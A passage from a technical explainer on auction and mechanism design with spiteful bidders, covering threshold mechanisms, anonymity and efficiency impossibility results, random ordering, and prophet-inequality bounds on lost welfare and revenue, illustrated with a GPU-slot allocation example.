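The main advance in the 2025 theorem by Aradhye and colleagues is that it reaches the same conclusion from the milder kind of spite. Paes Leme and colleagues initially allow any secondary goal, then show in an appendix that it is enough if each agent might wish any given rival well or ill. An agent that wishes A ill in their sense would hurt A even if C gained, which corresponds to the extreme condition.

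The two papers also treat ties differently. In the main model of Paes Leme and colleagues, agents report which outcome they prefer when the price equals their value. Without these reports, the paper's characterisation can fail at exact ties and when some agent's value is zero. For example, if B's value is exactly its price of $8, a spiteful B wants to take the slot from A and a kind B wants to leave it, so no tie rule suits both.

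Paes Leme and colleagues also consider decisions that all agents share, such as where to build a hospital. Even with money available, the only mechanisms that survive are dictatorships and rules with two possible results, where a result includes the payments. This excludes the Groves rule for the shared data cache in the first section. The cache cost $15 and was worth $10, $7 and $4 to A, B and C. If B reports $2 instead of $7, the reports add up to $16, so the cache still gets built and B still pays $1. But A's payment rises from $4 to $9, and C pays $3 instead of receiving $2. B has made A and C each $5 worse off at no cost to itself, this time by understating its value.

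Without money, non-bossiness leads to serial dictatorship, in which agents choose one after another in a fixed order. Papai (1996) proved that a rule for allocating a single object must be a serial dictatorship if it is strategyproof (no agent gains by lying, whatever the others report), non-bossy and Pareto-optimal (no other allocation would make someone better off and nobody worse off). *Who Picks First?* (2026) gives a related result for several objects, where agents choose in a fixed order and each has a fixed quota.

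A threshold mechanism is a serial dictatorship with a price attached to each turn. Without prices, the first agent would take the slot for the slightest benefit. If B goes first at a price of $8, the slot passes to A unless it is worth at least $8 to B. The slot can still go to the agent who values it less. If B's value were $8.50 and A's still $10, B would get the slot.

### Obvious strategy-proofness

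Another way to strengthen truthfulness is designed for confused agents rather than malicious ones. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) asks when an agent can see that honesty is best without working through what its rivals might do. He calls a strategy obviously dominant if, at the point where any deviation first differs from it, the *best* possible result of deviating is no better than the *worst* possible result of following the strategy. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has such a strategy.

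The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test because B's best possible outcome from reporting 8, winning at a low price, is better than the worst possible outcome from truthfully reporting 7, which is losing. An ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains, passes the test. While the price is below $7, B can do no better by quitting than by staying in with a plan to quit at $7, and once the price is above $7, B can only lose money or gain nothing by staying. In Li's laboratory experiment, participants played the dominant strategy significantly more often in obviously strategy-proof mechanisms than in merely strategy-proof versions with the same outcomes. The difference persisted after five rounds with feedback.

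But simplicity doesn't protect against spite. In the ascending auction, A pays the price at which its last rival quits. If B knows that A will stay in until $10, it can quit at $9.99 and leave A with a gain of one cent, just as in the sealed-bid version. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) shows that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms also prevent any group of agents from deviating together in a way that strictly benefits every member, but this doesn't stop B, which acts alone and gains nothing.

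Threshold mechanisms pass Li's test when the operator makes the offers one at a time. If B is offered the slot at $8, it compares a certain loss of $1 with a certain payoff of 0 and doesn't need to think about A or C. Paes Leme and colleagues note that, in general, neither non-bossiness nor obvious strategy-proofness implies the other. For a single item, however, guarding against spite rules out more mechanisms than guarding against confusion, because the non-bossy mechanisms they characterise are all obviously strategy-proof in this sequential form, while the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof but bossy.

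Without payments, the two approaches are again similar. *Obvious Dominance and Random Priority* (Pycia and Troyan, 2016) shows that random priority is the only obviously strategy-proof mechanism that is also Pareto-efficient and treats agents symmetrically. Random priority is a serial dictatorship whose order the operator draws by lot.

### What the theorem assumes

The most important premise is that the mechanism uses no randomness. Paes Leme and colleagues point out that a small amount of randomness can make almost any truthful mechanism for a single item non-bossy. With a small probability, the operator replaces the original mechanism with one in which any change in an agent's report affects that agent's own expected outcome.

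For example, suppose all values are below $12. The operator runs a second-price auction with probability 99%. Otherwise it picks one of the three agents at random and offers it the slot at a price drawn evenly between $0 and $12, selling if the agent's report is at least that price. The agents report before they learn which procedure applies. If B reports 9.99 instead of its true value of 7, it risks having to buy the slot for more than $7. On average, the higher report costs B about an eighth of a cent and A about $2.96. An agent with costless spite puts its own expected payoff first, so it reports 7.

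This mechanism is truthful and individually rational, and it usually gives the slot to the agent that values it most, which no threshold mechanism can guarantee. It is fragile, because the slightest weighted spite would make B pay the eighth of a cent. But because it exists, Theorem 1 can show only that costless spite rules out good deterministic auctions, not good auctions in general.

For three or more agents, the theorem also requires that values can go down to zero. Suppose everyone knew that the slot was worth at least $1 to every agent. The rule that lets B choose between A and C would then be spite-free truthful, since C would always gain when A lost. That rule is not a threshold mechanism, so the theorem would fail. The theorem would still hold under the extreme condition in this example, because B can hurt A without losing anything itself.

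Other premises matter less. If an operator ran a threshold mechanism and also paid each agent $1 for taking part, it would violate only the condition on negative payments. If individual rationality were not required, a $1 entry fee would be just as harmless to incentives. Aradhye and colleagues acknowledge that letting agents report only a single number loses some generality, though they consider it natural when there is one item. The corresponding characterisation for several items is still open.

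Finally, the theorem's standard is ex post, so the second-price auction fails it even when B knows too little about its rivals' values to exaggerate safely.

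## Why anonymity or efficiency leaves only the mechanism that never allocates

A threshold mechanism makes offers in an order that doesn't depend on the agents' reports, so A gets an earlier offer than B only because of who A is. The operator might therefore want an anonymous mechanism. Or it might accept favouritism but require efficiency, so that the slot never goes to an agent that reported less than a rival. By Corollary 1 of Aradhye and colleagues, a mechanism that is individually rational, spite-free truthful and anonymous must be the null mechanism, which never sells the slot. Corollary 2 gives the same result with efficiency in place of anonymity. They omit the proofs, which take only a few lines given Theorem 1.

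### One pair of reports against every threshold mechanism

Theorem 1 leaves only threshold mechanisms to check, and a threshold mechanism is null when every price is infinite. So suppose at least one price is finite. For example, let agent A come first with a price of $6 and agent B come second with a price of $8, and choose two different numbers above both prices, such as 9 and 10.

- If A reports 9 and B reports 10, A buys for $6.
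- If A reports 10 and B reports 9, A again buys for $6.

The mechanism is not anonymous. A wins when A reports 9 and B reports 10, so anonymity would require B to win when the two reports are swapped. The mechanism is also not efficient, because A wins with the lower report.

The same holds for other prices, as long as the two reports exceed every finite price. If both prices are finite, the agent that comes first in the order wins. If only one is finite, as in a single-buyer offer, the agent facing that price wins. Either way, swapping the reports doesn't change the winner, so in one of the two cases the winner has reported less than its rival. With more agents, let each report a different number above every finite price. The first agent in the order with a finite price then wins, no matter which agent reports which number. Only the null mechanism satisfies either requirement. Because it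 never allocates, it treats all agents alike and never picks the wrong winner.

This argument does not depend on ties, which matters because strict anonymity causes problems at ties even when agents are selfish. Ashlagi and Serizawa (2011), in *Characterizing Vickrey allocation rule by anonymity*, avoid those problems by using a weaker condition, anonymity in welfare. It requires that when two agents swap values, they also swap payoffs, but not necessarily the item and the payment. A second-price auction meets this condition however it breaks ties, because the winner and loser of a tie both gain nothing.

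Threshold mechanisms fail even the weaker condition that agents with equal values get equal payoffs. If A and B both value the slot at $10 in the example above, A gains $4 and B gains nothing. Corollary 1 would therefore still hold if the operator required only this condition. The condition has some practical importance. Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa (2026), in *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences*, point out that auctioneers in the United States have faced lawsuits over rules that discriminate among bidders, while inefficiency usually has no legal consequences.

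### For selfish agents, fairness brings efficiency with it

An operator facing selfish agents can have both anonymity and efficiency by running a second-price auction. Ashlagi and Serizawa prove that if the item always goes to someone and nobody receives money, the second-price auction is the only rule that is dominant-strategy truthful, individually rational and anonymous in welfare. Under these conditions, an operator that requires anonymity for the sake of fairness also gets efficiency.

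Kazumura and colleagues prove a similar result for several different objects when each agent can receive at most one. Truthfulness, individual rationality and equal payoffs for identical agents together imply efficiency, provided that every object is allocated and no agent receives a subsidy. Their proof requires a wide range of possible preferences, including ones in which an agent's wealth affects what it will pay. They must also require that every object is allocated, because a seller that never sells anything meets all their other conditions.

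When agents are selfish, a seller who may keep the item still has useful mechanisms to choose from. Sakai (2013), in *Axiomatizations of second price auctions with a reserve price*, combines truthfulness with a weak form of efficiency and non-imposition, which means that an agent with a value of zero pays nothing. The only rules that meet these conditions are second-price auctions with a reserve price, below which the seller does not sell, and the rule that never trades. This is the closest result to Corollary 2 for selfish agents. The rule that never trades qualifies in both results, but none of the auctions qualify under costless spite.

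The auctions fail here because a spiteful B can raise the price A pays. *Characterization of Vickrey auction with reserve price for multiple objects* (Basu and Mukherjee, 2018) derives the same reserve-price auctions from anonymity in welfare and other conditions, including a version of non-bossiness. That version ignores payments, so it doesn't stop B from raising A's price. If non-bossiness also covers payments, only threshold mechanisms remain, and the null mechanism is the only anonymous one among them.

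### An efficient mechanism that wastes everything

Corollary 2 has an odd ring, since few people would call an operator efficient for leaving a GPU idle every hour. Wakabayashi, Sakai and Shinozaki (2025), in *Strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with hard budget constraints*, use clearer terms. They show that, for individually rational outcomes, full efficiency consists of two conditions:

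- no wastage, meaning that somebody always gets the item;
- constrained efficiency, meaning that if the item stays sold or stays unsold, no change can benefit an agent or the seller without hurting someone else.

When an agent's payoff is its value minus its payment, constrained efficiency is the same as the weak efficiency that Aradhye and colleagues require. The null mechanism, which never allocates, satisfies this condition but violates the no-wastage condition as badly as possible.

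A mechanism can avoid wastage even when agents are spiteful. For example, the operator can offer the slot to A at $6, then to B at $8, and then give it to C for free. This threshold mechanism always allocates the slot, but the operator can't make sure that the right agent gets it.

Corollary 2 is more informative than a theorem about full efficiency would be, because it also covers mechanisms that sometimes hold the slot back. Paes Leme and colleagues had already noted that no deterministic mechanism robust to secondary goals always gives a single item to the agent that values it most. Their observation left open whether a robust mechanism could hold the slot back in awkward cases and otherwise pick the right agent, as a second-price auction with a reserve price does for selfish agents. Corollary 2 shows that the only robust mechanism that never picks the wrong agent is the one that never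 allocates the slot.

### When values have a ceiling

The proof of both corollaries requires that, for any finite price, there are two different values above it. This holds in Theorem 1 because values can be any non-negative number. Suppose instead that values are whole dollars up to $12. The operator can then offer the slot to one agent after another at $11.50. Only an agent with a value of $12 accepts, so the slot never goes to a lower bidder. This threshold mechanism is efficient in the weak sense but sometimes sells the slot, so Corollary 2 fails for such values. The mechanism is still unfair, because if A and B both value the slot at $12, only one of them gets it and gains 50 cents.

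*Collusion-proof and Fair Auctions* (Hagen 2019) describes a mechanism that removes this unfairness. With the numbers above, the operator would also pay each loser 50 cents whenever the slot sells. Everyone then gains 50 cents if somebody reports 12, and nothing otherwise. Hagen studied collusion rather than spite, but the two problems overlap because a mechanism that resists collusion in his sense must also rule out favours between bidders that leave the giver no worse off. He proves that a mechanism can resist collusion and give equal agents equal payoffs, without giving everyone the same payoff whatever they report, if and only if the possible values include a highest one with a gap below it.

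Hagen's mechanism also withstands costless spite. An agent can hurt the others only by stopping a sale. Only an agent that is alone in valuing the slot at $12 can do that, and it loses 50 cents by doing so. But the mechanism pays losers, which Aradhye and colleagues do not allow. Kazumura and colleagues give as a reason for such a ban that subsidies attract "fake" bidders who barely want the item and come for the money. The slot also stays idle unless some agent has the highest possible value, so this exception matters little unless such values are common.

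### Drawing the order at random

A more practical way out is to let the mechanism randomise. Randomisation also helps with a related problem, in which members of a group nominate one another for a prize and nobody's nomination may affect their own chance of winning. According to the survey *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (2022), this restriction on nominations conflicts with anonymity, and randomisation resolves the conflict. Sometimes withholding the prize also resolves it, for example by awarding the prize only to someone with more than half of the nominations. By Corollary 1, sometimes withholding the slot does not help against costless spite, but randomisation does.

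Suppose the operator offers the slot to every agent at $6, in one of the six possible orders, chosen uniformly at random. A and B, who value the slot at $10 and $7, would both accept, and each comes before the other half the time. A's expected payoff is therefore half of $10 − $6, or $2, and B's is half of $7 − $6, or $0.50. The table shows what a single agent can do by lying.

| Reports | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff | C's expected payoff |
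|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A reports less than 6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B reports less than 6 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| C reports 6 or more | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

C can hurt both rivals, but only by taking a one-in-three chance of paying $6 for something it values at $4. An agent with costless spite would refuse.

Aradhye and colleagues do not analyse random orders, but their proof can be used to show that this holds in general. Once the operator draws an order, the agents face an ordinary threshold mechanism. If they see the order before reporting, Theorem 1 applies directly.

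If the agents report before the order is drawn, honesty is still best on average, because it is best in every order. *Prophet Inequalities with Limited Information* (2013) uses the term "universally truthful" for a lottery over truthful deterministic mechanisms, and notes that all posted-price mechanisms have this property. A spiteful B might still tell a lie that leaves its expected payoff unchanged. Such a lie cannot raise B's payoff in any order, so it cannot lower it in any order either, or the average would fall. In a threshold mechanism, a lie that does not lower B's payoff never hurts a rival, even if some other rival would gain. This guarantee is the extreme condition from the proof of Theorem 1. So the lie hurts no rival in any order, and therefore none on average.

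The ordinary condition would not be enough for this last step. If B's lie hurt A and helped C in one order, but hurt C by the same amount in another, C's gain and loss could cancel out, leaving only the harm to A.

Finally, the agents are treated equally before the draw. They all face the same price and have the same chance of each place in the order, so if A and C swap reports, they also swap their chances of winning and their expected payments. After the draw, their outcomes can differ even if their reports are the same. If A and B both value the slot at $10, one of them gains $4 and the other gains nothing. If the operator wanted anonymity to avoid charges of favouritism, a fair draw is enough, provided the agents believe it was fair. However, a draw inside a data centre is hard for outsiders to check. Kazumura and colleagues consider only deterministic mechanisms, partly because these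 are simple and transparent.

*Bounds on the revenue gap of linear posted pricing* (2020) studies a mechanism of this kind for a divisible item and selfish agents, with a single price per unit and a random order.

If the common price is zero, the mechanism becomes a free lottery. The first agent in the order always takes the slot, so A, B and C each get it a third of the time, whatever they report. Each possible order is again a threshold mechanism, and the lottery treats all agents alike before the draw and never leaves the slot idle. Since reports have no effect, even an agent that would pay to hurt a rival can't do so by misreporting. Honesty is optimal only in the trivial sense that lying achieves nothing, and the operator earns nothing and learns nothing about who needs the slot.

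### Why a draw cannot restore efficiency

Drawing the order at random makes the mechanism anonymous because A comes before B in half of the orders and after B in the other half, so the unfairness averages out. Misallocation doesn't average out. At a common price of $6, B gets the slot half the time although A values it more, and no other order can make up for this, because the best it can do is give the slot to A. By Corollary 2, every threshold mechanism with a finite price sometimes picks the wrong agent, so any lottery that includes one does too.

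More elaborate lotteries also fail. Suppose the operator may run any lottery in which only the highest bidder can win. A values the slot at $10 and reports this honestly, while B reports $9.99. If A's value were $9.98, an honest A would lose to B and get nothing. If it reported $10 instead, it would do at most two cents worse than an A that really values the slot at $10. Since lying must not benefit A, an A with a value of $10 can expect to gain at most two cents.

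But B loses whether it reports 9.99 or its true value of 7, and so does C. To stop B from hurting A at no loss to itself, the mechanism must keep A's expected gain just as small when B is honest. The same argument applies to reports ever closer to 10, so A must gain nothing at all. An A with a value of 12 must also gain nothing. But if it reported 10, it would expect to gain $2 times the chance that a report of 10 wins, so that chance must be zero. The same argument works for any value, so the operator can never allocate the slot.

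So costless spite rules out exact efficiency even for randomised mechanisms, though they can come very close. The mixture from the previous section runs a second-price auction 99% of the time and picks the wrong agent only in some of the remaining 1% of cases. It also treats the agents alike before the draw.

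## How much value and revenue the surviving mechanisms lose

An operator that wants a deterministic mechanism that doesn't always leave the slot idle has to choose an order and a list of prices. Sometimes the slot will then go to the wrong agent, or to nobody. The expected loss depends on which values are likely, so the operator now needs a probability distribution over them.

In the usual test case, each agent's value is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. (Multiplying the values by 12 gives a GPU slot worth up to $12.) The distribution matters only for computing averages. The mechanism must still be spite-free for every list of non-negative values, so Theorem 1 still applies.

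Revenue is what the operator collects. Welfare is the value of the slot to the agent that gets it, or zero if nobody does. Payments only move money between the agents and the operator, so welfare equals revenue plus the agents' payoffs.

### The best prices for revenue

Aradhye and colleagues find the best prices by starting with the last agent in the queue. If only one agent is left, that agent accepts a price of t with probability 1 − t, so the price earns t(1 − t) on average. The best price is 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average.

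Now put another agent in front, and let γ be the average revenue from the agents behind it. The new agent buys with probability 1 − t. Otherwise the operator moves on and expects γ. Average revenue is therefore

t(1 − t) + tγ = t(1 + γ − t).

This is highest at t = (1 + γ)/2, where it equals t². So the revenue from any queue is the square of the first price in it, and the prices, counted from the back, satisfy

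t₁ = 1/2, tₖ₊₁ = (1 + tₖ²)/2.

Counting from the last agent in line, the first three prices are 1/2, 5/8 and 89/128 (about 0.695). Average revenue is 1/4 with one agent, 25/64 (about 0.391) with two and about 0.483 with three. The agent at the front faces the highest price because, if it refuses, the operator can still expect revenue from all the agents behind it.

For selfish bidders, the auction with the highest revenue is a second-price auction with a reserve price. Lecture notes by Livanos place the reserve where the "virtual value" φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) reaches zero. Here F(v) is the probability of a value below v, and f is the density. For our distribution φ(v) = 2v − 1, so the reserve is 1/2. An auction's expected revenue equals the winner's expected virtual value, which for *n* bidders works out at

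(n − 1 + 2⁻ⁿ)/(n + 1).

This gives 1/4, 5/12 and 17/32 for one, two and three bidders, so the threshold mechanism loses nothing with one agent, about 6% with two and 9% with three. The loss peaks at 10.6% with five or six agents and then shrinks.

With two honest bidders, a second-price auction without a reserve earns 1/3 on average, less than the 25/64 from the best threshold mechanism. An operator running such an auction for two agents would therefore gain revenue by making it spite-free, provided the operator knew the distribution of values. With three honest bidders, the auction earns 1/2, slightly more than the best threshold mechanism's 0.483.

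### The best prices for welfare

An operator that cares about welfare should sell to an agent whenever its value exceeds what the rest of the queue would yield on average. So each agent's price should equal the expected welfare from the agents behind it. The last agent gets the slot for free, which yields 1/2. If G is the expected welfare from the agents behind, adding an agent in front raises it to

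E[max(v, G)] = G · G + (1 − G)(1 + G)/2 = (1 + G²)/2.

This recursion happens to match the one for the revenue prices because the distribution is uniform. Expected welfare is 1/2, 5/8 and 89/128 for one, two and three agents. For three agents, the prices from front to back are 5/8, 1/2 and 0. An efficient auction yields the expected highest value, n/(n + 1), so the loss is about 6% with two agents and 7% with three, and it is no larger for any other number of agents.

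| Agents | Welfare, best thresholds | Welfare, efficient auction | Revenue, best thresholds | Revenue, best auction for selfish bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.391 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.531 |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.909 | 0.741 | 0.818 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.980 |

Except in the limit, no single list of prices achieves both the welfare and the revenue listed in the same row. With two agents, the prices that achieve the listed welfare earn revenue of only 0.25, and the prices that achieve the listed revenue yield welfare of only 0.539.

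### A random order with one common price

An operator that draws the order at random for the sake of anonymity might also charge everyone the same price p. With two agents, the slot sells unless both values are below p, and the buyer's average value is (1 + p)/2. Welfare is therefore

(1 − p²)(1 + p)/2.

Setting the slope to zero gives 3p² + 2p − 1 = 0, so p = 1/3 and welfare is 16/27, or about 0.593, compared with 0.625 for the best thresholds and 0.5 for a free lottery. With three agents, the best common price is about 0.455 and gives welfare of about 0.659, compared with 0.695 for the best thresholds. The loss in revenue is smaller. With two agents, a common price of 0.577 earns 0.385, while the best thresholds earn 0.391.

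The common price causes this loss, not the random order. The operator could instead set prices by place in the queue, offering the slot at 1/2 to whichever agent comes first and free to the other if the first refuses. Since the agents' values have the same distribution, welfare is again 0.625, and the random order still treats the agents alike.

### When more agents make the loss vanish

Aradhye and colleagues argue that the loss disappears with many similar agents. If every agent faces a price of 1 − ε, just below the highest possible value, adding agents makes it more likely that at least one will pay it. With enough agents, the slot almost always sells, and the operator collects nearly the most it could be worth to anyone. For example, a price of 0.9 sells the slot 65% of the time with ten agents and practically always with a hundred.

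This requires independent values drawn from the same distribution, with a finite maximum that the operator knows. Aradhye and colleagues set the maximum at 1 "without loss of generality", which is true only if the maximum is finite.

*Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* (Correa, Livanos and colleagues, 2025) covers values with no upper bound. It fixes a distribution, lets the number of agents grow, and compares the welfare from posted prices with the expected highest value. The loss still vanishes for some unbounded distributions, such as the exponential, but not for heavy-tailed ones such as the Pareto distribution, where the chance of a value above t falls only as a power of t. There the highest value tends to be far above the others however many agents there are, and a price low enough to sell reliably also lets agents with much lower values buy. In the worst such case, the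 best single price secures 71.2% of the expected highest value. With different prices for different places in the queue, the worst case is 77.6%, which the paper credits to Kennedy and Kertz.

They also fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the bids of 509 people for Cartier watches on eBay. For that distribution, the best single price secures about 73% of the expected highest value in a large market, and the Kennedy–Kertz formula gives about 81% for varying prices. The estimate is rough, since it pools 97 auctions and treats each person's highest bid as their value, but it suggests that heavy tails occur in real markets. The value of compute could also be heavy-tailed, if most jobs are routine and a few are extremely valuable.

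Another way to measure the loss is to count the extra agents needed to offset it. For uniform values, Correa and colleagues' formula implies that a large queue needs twice as many agents as an efficient auction to produce the same welfare. The recursion above gives a similar answer for small numbers, where 18 agents facing the best thresholds yield as much welfare as an efficient auction with ten. For exponential values the factor is about 1.78. For heavy-tailed distributions it is never higher than that, even though the percentage loss is largest there, because each extra agent adds more to the expected highest value.

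### What prophet inequalities guarantee

Aradhye and colleagues leave open how large the loss is for a given number of agents and for agents whose values have different distributions. Earlier papers that they do not cite answer much of this, at least for the worst case.

A prophet inequality compares a gambler with a prophet. The gambler knows the distributions of several independent values, sees the values one at a time, and must accept or reject each before seeing the next. The prophet sees them all and takes the highest. The gambler does best by accepting a value if it reaches a threshold. Since the values are independent, a rejected value gives no information about later ones, so for a given order the gambler can set every threshold in advance. These thresholds correspond to the prices in a threshold mechanism, and the prophet corresponds to an efficient auction.

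By a classic result, a gambler using a single threshold can always get at least half of what the prophet gets, whatever the arrival order. Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania prove this by splitting welfare into revenue and the agents' payoffs. Let V be the expected highest value, p = V/2 the price everyone faces, and q the probability that the slot sells.

- Average revenue is qp.
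- The slot is still available when agent *i*'s turn comes with probability at least 1 − q, whatever agent *i*'s own value is. So the agents' payoffs add up, on average, to at least 1 − q times the expected sum of the amounts by which values exceed p.
- That sum is at least the highest value minus p, which averages V − p = p.

Welfare is therefore at least qp + (1 − q)p = p, or half of V. The second step requires the agents' values to be independent, because otherwise the slot might tend to be sold already when agent *i* values it most. Brown University's *The Prophet Inequality* (2022) shows that a price at which the slot sells exactly half the time gives the same guarantee.

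For two agents with uniform values, V/2 is 1/3, which is also the best common price found above. This price secures 89% of V, so the value secured can be far above the guaranteed half.

*The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples* (2018) gives the standard example in which the gambler can get at most one half. Suppose the slot is always worth $1 to A, while B values it at $100 with a probability of 1% and at nothing otherwise. An efficient auction yields $1.99 on average. If A comes first, no price yields more than $1 on average, because the operator must either sell to A or wait for B, and each option has an expected value of $1.

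But in a threshold mechanism the operator chooses the order. It can offer the slot to B at $50 and then to A for free, which yields the full $1.99. The right benchmark for unlike agents is therefore the problem in which the gambler picks the order. Peng and Tang (2026) prove in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* that the gambler can then always secure 74.5% of V. Their algorithm inspects the values in a partly random order. The best single order does at least as well as the average over orders, so some deterministic threshold mechanism also reaches 74.5%, although finding the best order can be computationally hard.

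This is almost the best guarantee possible, because no guarantee can exceed about 74.54% even when all values have the same distribution and the order is irrelevant. *Posted Price Mechanisms and Optimal Threshold Strategies* shows that the gambler can reach that figure with identical distributions. So in the worst case, an operator that chooses the order loses almost nothing extra when the agents differ. Peng and Tang report that Hill and Kertz found the exact worst-case ratio for each number of identical agents in 1982.

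If the operator draws the order at random, it can guarantee less. *Prophet Secretary and Matching* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves a guarantee of 68.8%. *Prophet Inequalities* (Giambartolomei, Mallmann-Trenn and Saona, 2023) shows that no guarantee can exceed 72.35% if the operator learns the order only as it unfolds. *Prophet Inequality* (Bubna and Chiplunkar, 2022) gives a ceiling of 72.54% for an operator that knows the whole random order before setting prices. Both ceilings are below 74.5%, so an operator can guarantee more by choosing the order well.

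These guarantees allow a different price for each agent, which brings back the favouritism that the draw was meant to remove. In their survey of earlier work, Peng and Tang report a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%, when everyone faces the same price and the order is random. Personal prices cannot improve this guarantee if the operator must set them before drawing the order.

The same percentages apply to revenue, measured against the best auction for selfish bidders, when virtual values replace values. But if agents' values come from different distributions, a single threshold for virtual values usually means a different price for each agent, as Correa, Pizarro and Verdugo (2021) note in *Optimal Revenue Guarantees for Pricing in Large Markets*. A revenue guarantee with one threshold therefore doesn't imply that one common price is enough.

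### When the operator does not know the distribution

The operator of a threshold mechanism needs information about values to choose good prices, whereas a second-price auction without a reserve needs none because the bids set the price. Suppose the operator expects three agents with values up to $12 and posts the prices that would maximize revenue, about $8.34, $7.50 and $6. If values only go up to $6, the mechanism almost never sells, while a second-price auction with honest bidders would earn $3 on average. If values go up to $24, the posted prices earn about $7.70, while the best prices for that range would earn $11.60.

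An operator that knows nothing about the agents' values can hold a free lottery, which yields on average at least 1/*n* of the highest value, whatever the values are. No fixed list of prices guarantees more. Suppose every agent's value is above all the finite prices, and on rare occasions one agent, picked at random, has an enormous value. The first agent with a finite price always takes the slot, and on those occasions it has only a 1/*n* chance of being the agent with the enormous value.

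*The Prophet Inequality Can Be Solved Optimally with a Single Set of Samples* shows that one past value from each agent's distribution is enough to restore the guarantee of one half, if the operator posts the highest of these values as the price. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2016), in *Prophet Inequalities Made Easy*, show that if every price is off by less than ε, the guaranteed welfare falls by at most a constant times *n*ε.

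But spite makes the data harder to collect. The operator cannot use B's report to adjust A's price, because B could then raise that price at no cost to itself, as in a second-price auction. Using today's reports to set tomorrow's prices only delays the problem. If B is losing today, it can exaggerate its value to raise A's price tomorrow, and this costs B nothing if it doesn't expect to buy then. So the past values have to come from agents that don't care what A pays, or from records that B cannot influence.

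## Agents that accept a loss to hurt a rival

Under a threshold mechanism, no agent can hurt another without a loss to itself, but an agent can still choose to accept that loss. Suppose the operator offers a GPU slot first to C and then to A, each at $5, and the slot is worth $4 to C and $10 to A. If both are honest, C declines and A buys, gaining $5. If C instead claims a value above $5, C buys at a loss of $1 and A gets nothing. If C has weighted spite and puts a weight of α on its rivals' payoffs, its utility is −1 if it lies and −5α if it is honest, so it lies if α is more than 1/5.

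A smaller α only requires different values. C lies whenever

(C's price − C's value) < α · (A's value − A's price).

If C values the slot at $4.99, the lie costs C a cent, and A's gain can be as large as we like. So for every positive α, C lies at some values.

The damage is milder when C can't see A's value. The prices that maximise revenue from three honest agents with values spread evenly between $0 and $12 were about $8.34, $7.50 and $6. At these prices, if the first agent declines, two honest agents behind it can expect to gain a total of $1.78. With α = 1/2, preventing that gain is worth 89 cents to the first agent, so it accepts whenever it values the slot at more than about $7.45. It buys somewhat too often, so the operator earns more.

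### What remains if agents may be selfish or spiteful

An operator rarely knows whether its agents are spiteful, so it might want a mechanism in which honesty is best both for selfish agents and for agents with some positive spite weight, however small. Aradhye and colleagues do not consider this requirement, but its consequences can be derived from their Theorem 1. The derivation keeps the theorem's assumptions that the mechanism is deterministic, is individually rational and never pays the agents.

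1. The mechanism must be spite-free truthful. If a lie raised an agent's own payoff, a selfish agent would tell it. If a lie left the agent's own payoff unchanged, helped no rival and hurt at least one, an agent with any positive α would tell it.

2. By Theorem 1, the mechanism is therefore a threshold mechanism.

3. At most one agent can ever receive a real offer. Suppose C comes first among the agents with finite prices, at a price above zero, and A comes next. Let C's value be just below C's price and A's value very high. As before, C then buys at a small loss to stop A.

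If the first finite price is zero, the agent offered that price always takes the slot, and the operator never reaches anyone else. So, apart from exact ties, only single-buyer offers and the null mechanism remain.

A single-buyer offer is truthful for every α. The designated buyer's rivals get 0 whether or not it buys, so it can't hurt them by lying, and no other agent's report affects the outcome.

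The loss is much larger than under costless spite. With values spread evenly between $0 and $12, a single-buyer offer yields average welfare of at most $6 and average revenue of at most $3, however many agents there are. With ten agents, the best thresholds yield about $10.33 in welfare and $8.90 in revenue. The operator can make the single-buyer offer fairer by choosing the buyer at random. An agent's report then matters only if that agent is chosen, and in that case its rivals get nothing whatever it reports.

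The requirement that the mechanism also suit selfish agents is essential. Suppose A and B are the only agents and the operator knows that both have a weight of exactly α, below 1. Let H be the higher report and L the lower. The operator gives the slot to the agent that reported H, charges it (L − α²H)/(1 − α²), and pays the other agent α(H − L)/(1 − α²). If α = 1/2, A honestly reports $10 and B honestly reports $7, then A pays $6 and B receives $2. A's payoff is $4 and B's is $2. After subtracting half of the rival's payoff, A is left with $3 and B with $0, the same as selfish agents would get in a second-price auction. The same holds for every pair of reports, so honesty is ex-post optimal and the slot always goes to the agent that values it most.

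But a selfish B would report 0 in this mechanism and collect $6.67, while the operator would pay A another $3.33. The mechanism works only if the operator knows α exactly and is willing to subsidise losers.

### Zik's impossibility theorem

Zik (2020), in *Ex-post implementation with social preferences*, studies agents that have private information about their own payoffs and about whether, and how much, they care about others. Earlier research had found mechanisms that work whatever the agents' social preferences are, and others that work whatever the agents believe about one another's payoffs. To do both, a mechanism must make honesty ex-post optimal for every combination of payoffs and social preferences, and Zik proves that no deterministic mechanism can do this.

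Taken literally, this conflicts with the result above. A single-buyer offer is deterministic, and honesty is optimal in it whatever the agents' values and spite weights are. The null mechanism is a simpler exception. So the theorem must exclude mechanisms in which reports have no effect. It must also either exclude those in which only one agent's report matters or allow a wider range of social preferences. With a wider range, even a single-buyer offer would not be truthful, because an agent that disliked being ahead of others more than it liked money would refuse a profitable offer.

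An older theorem helps to explain why single-buyer offers are special. *The Limits of Ex-Post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) considers agents that each have several pieces of private information and whose valuations depend on what the others know. It shows that, for generic valuations, a deterministic rule can be ex-post truthful only if it chooses the same outcome whatever the agents report. "Generic" means that the result holds for typical valuations but can fail for special ones.

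Weighted spite makes an agent's preferences depend on other agents' private values. C knows its own value and spite weight, but how much it minds losing to A depends on A's value, which only A knows. A mechanism that lets both agents influence the outcome has to account for both agents' trade-offs at once. In a single-buyer offer, the buyer can decide whether to accept without knowing anything about the others.

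Zik's theorem applies only to the ex-post standard. Daske and March show in *Efficient incentives with social preferences* that groups of three or more can reach efficient decisions if honesty only has to be best on average.

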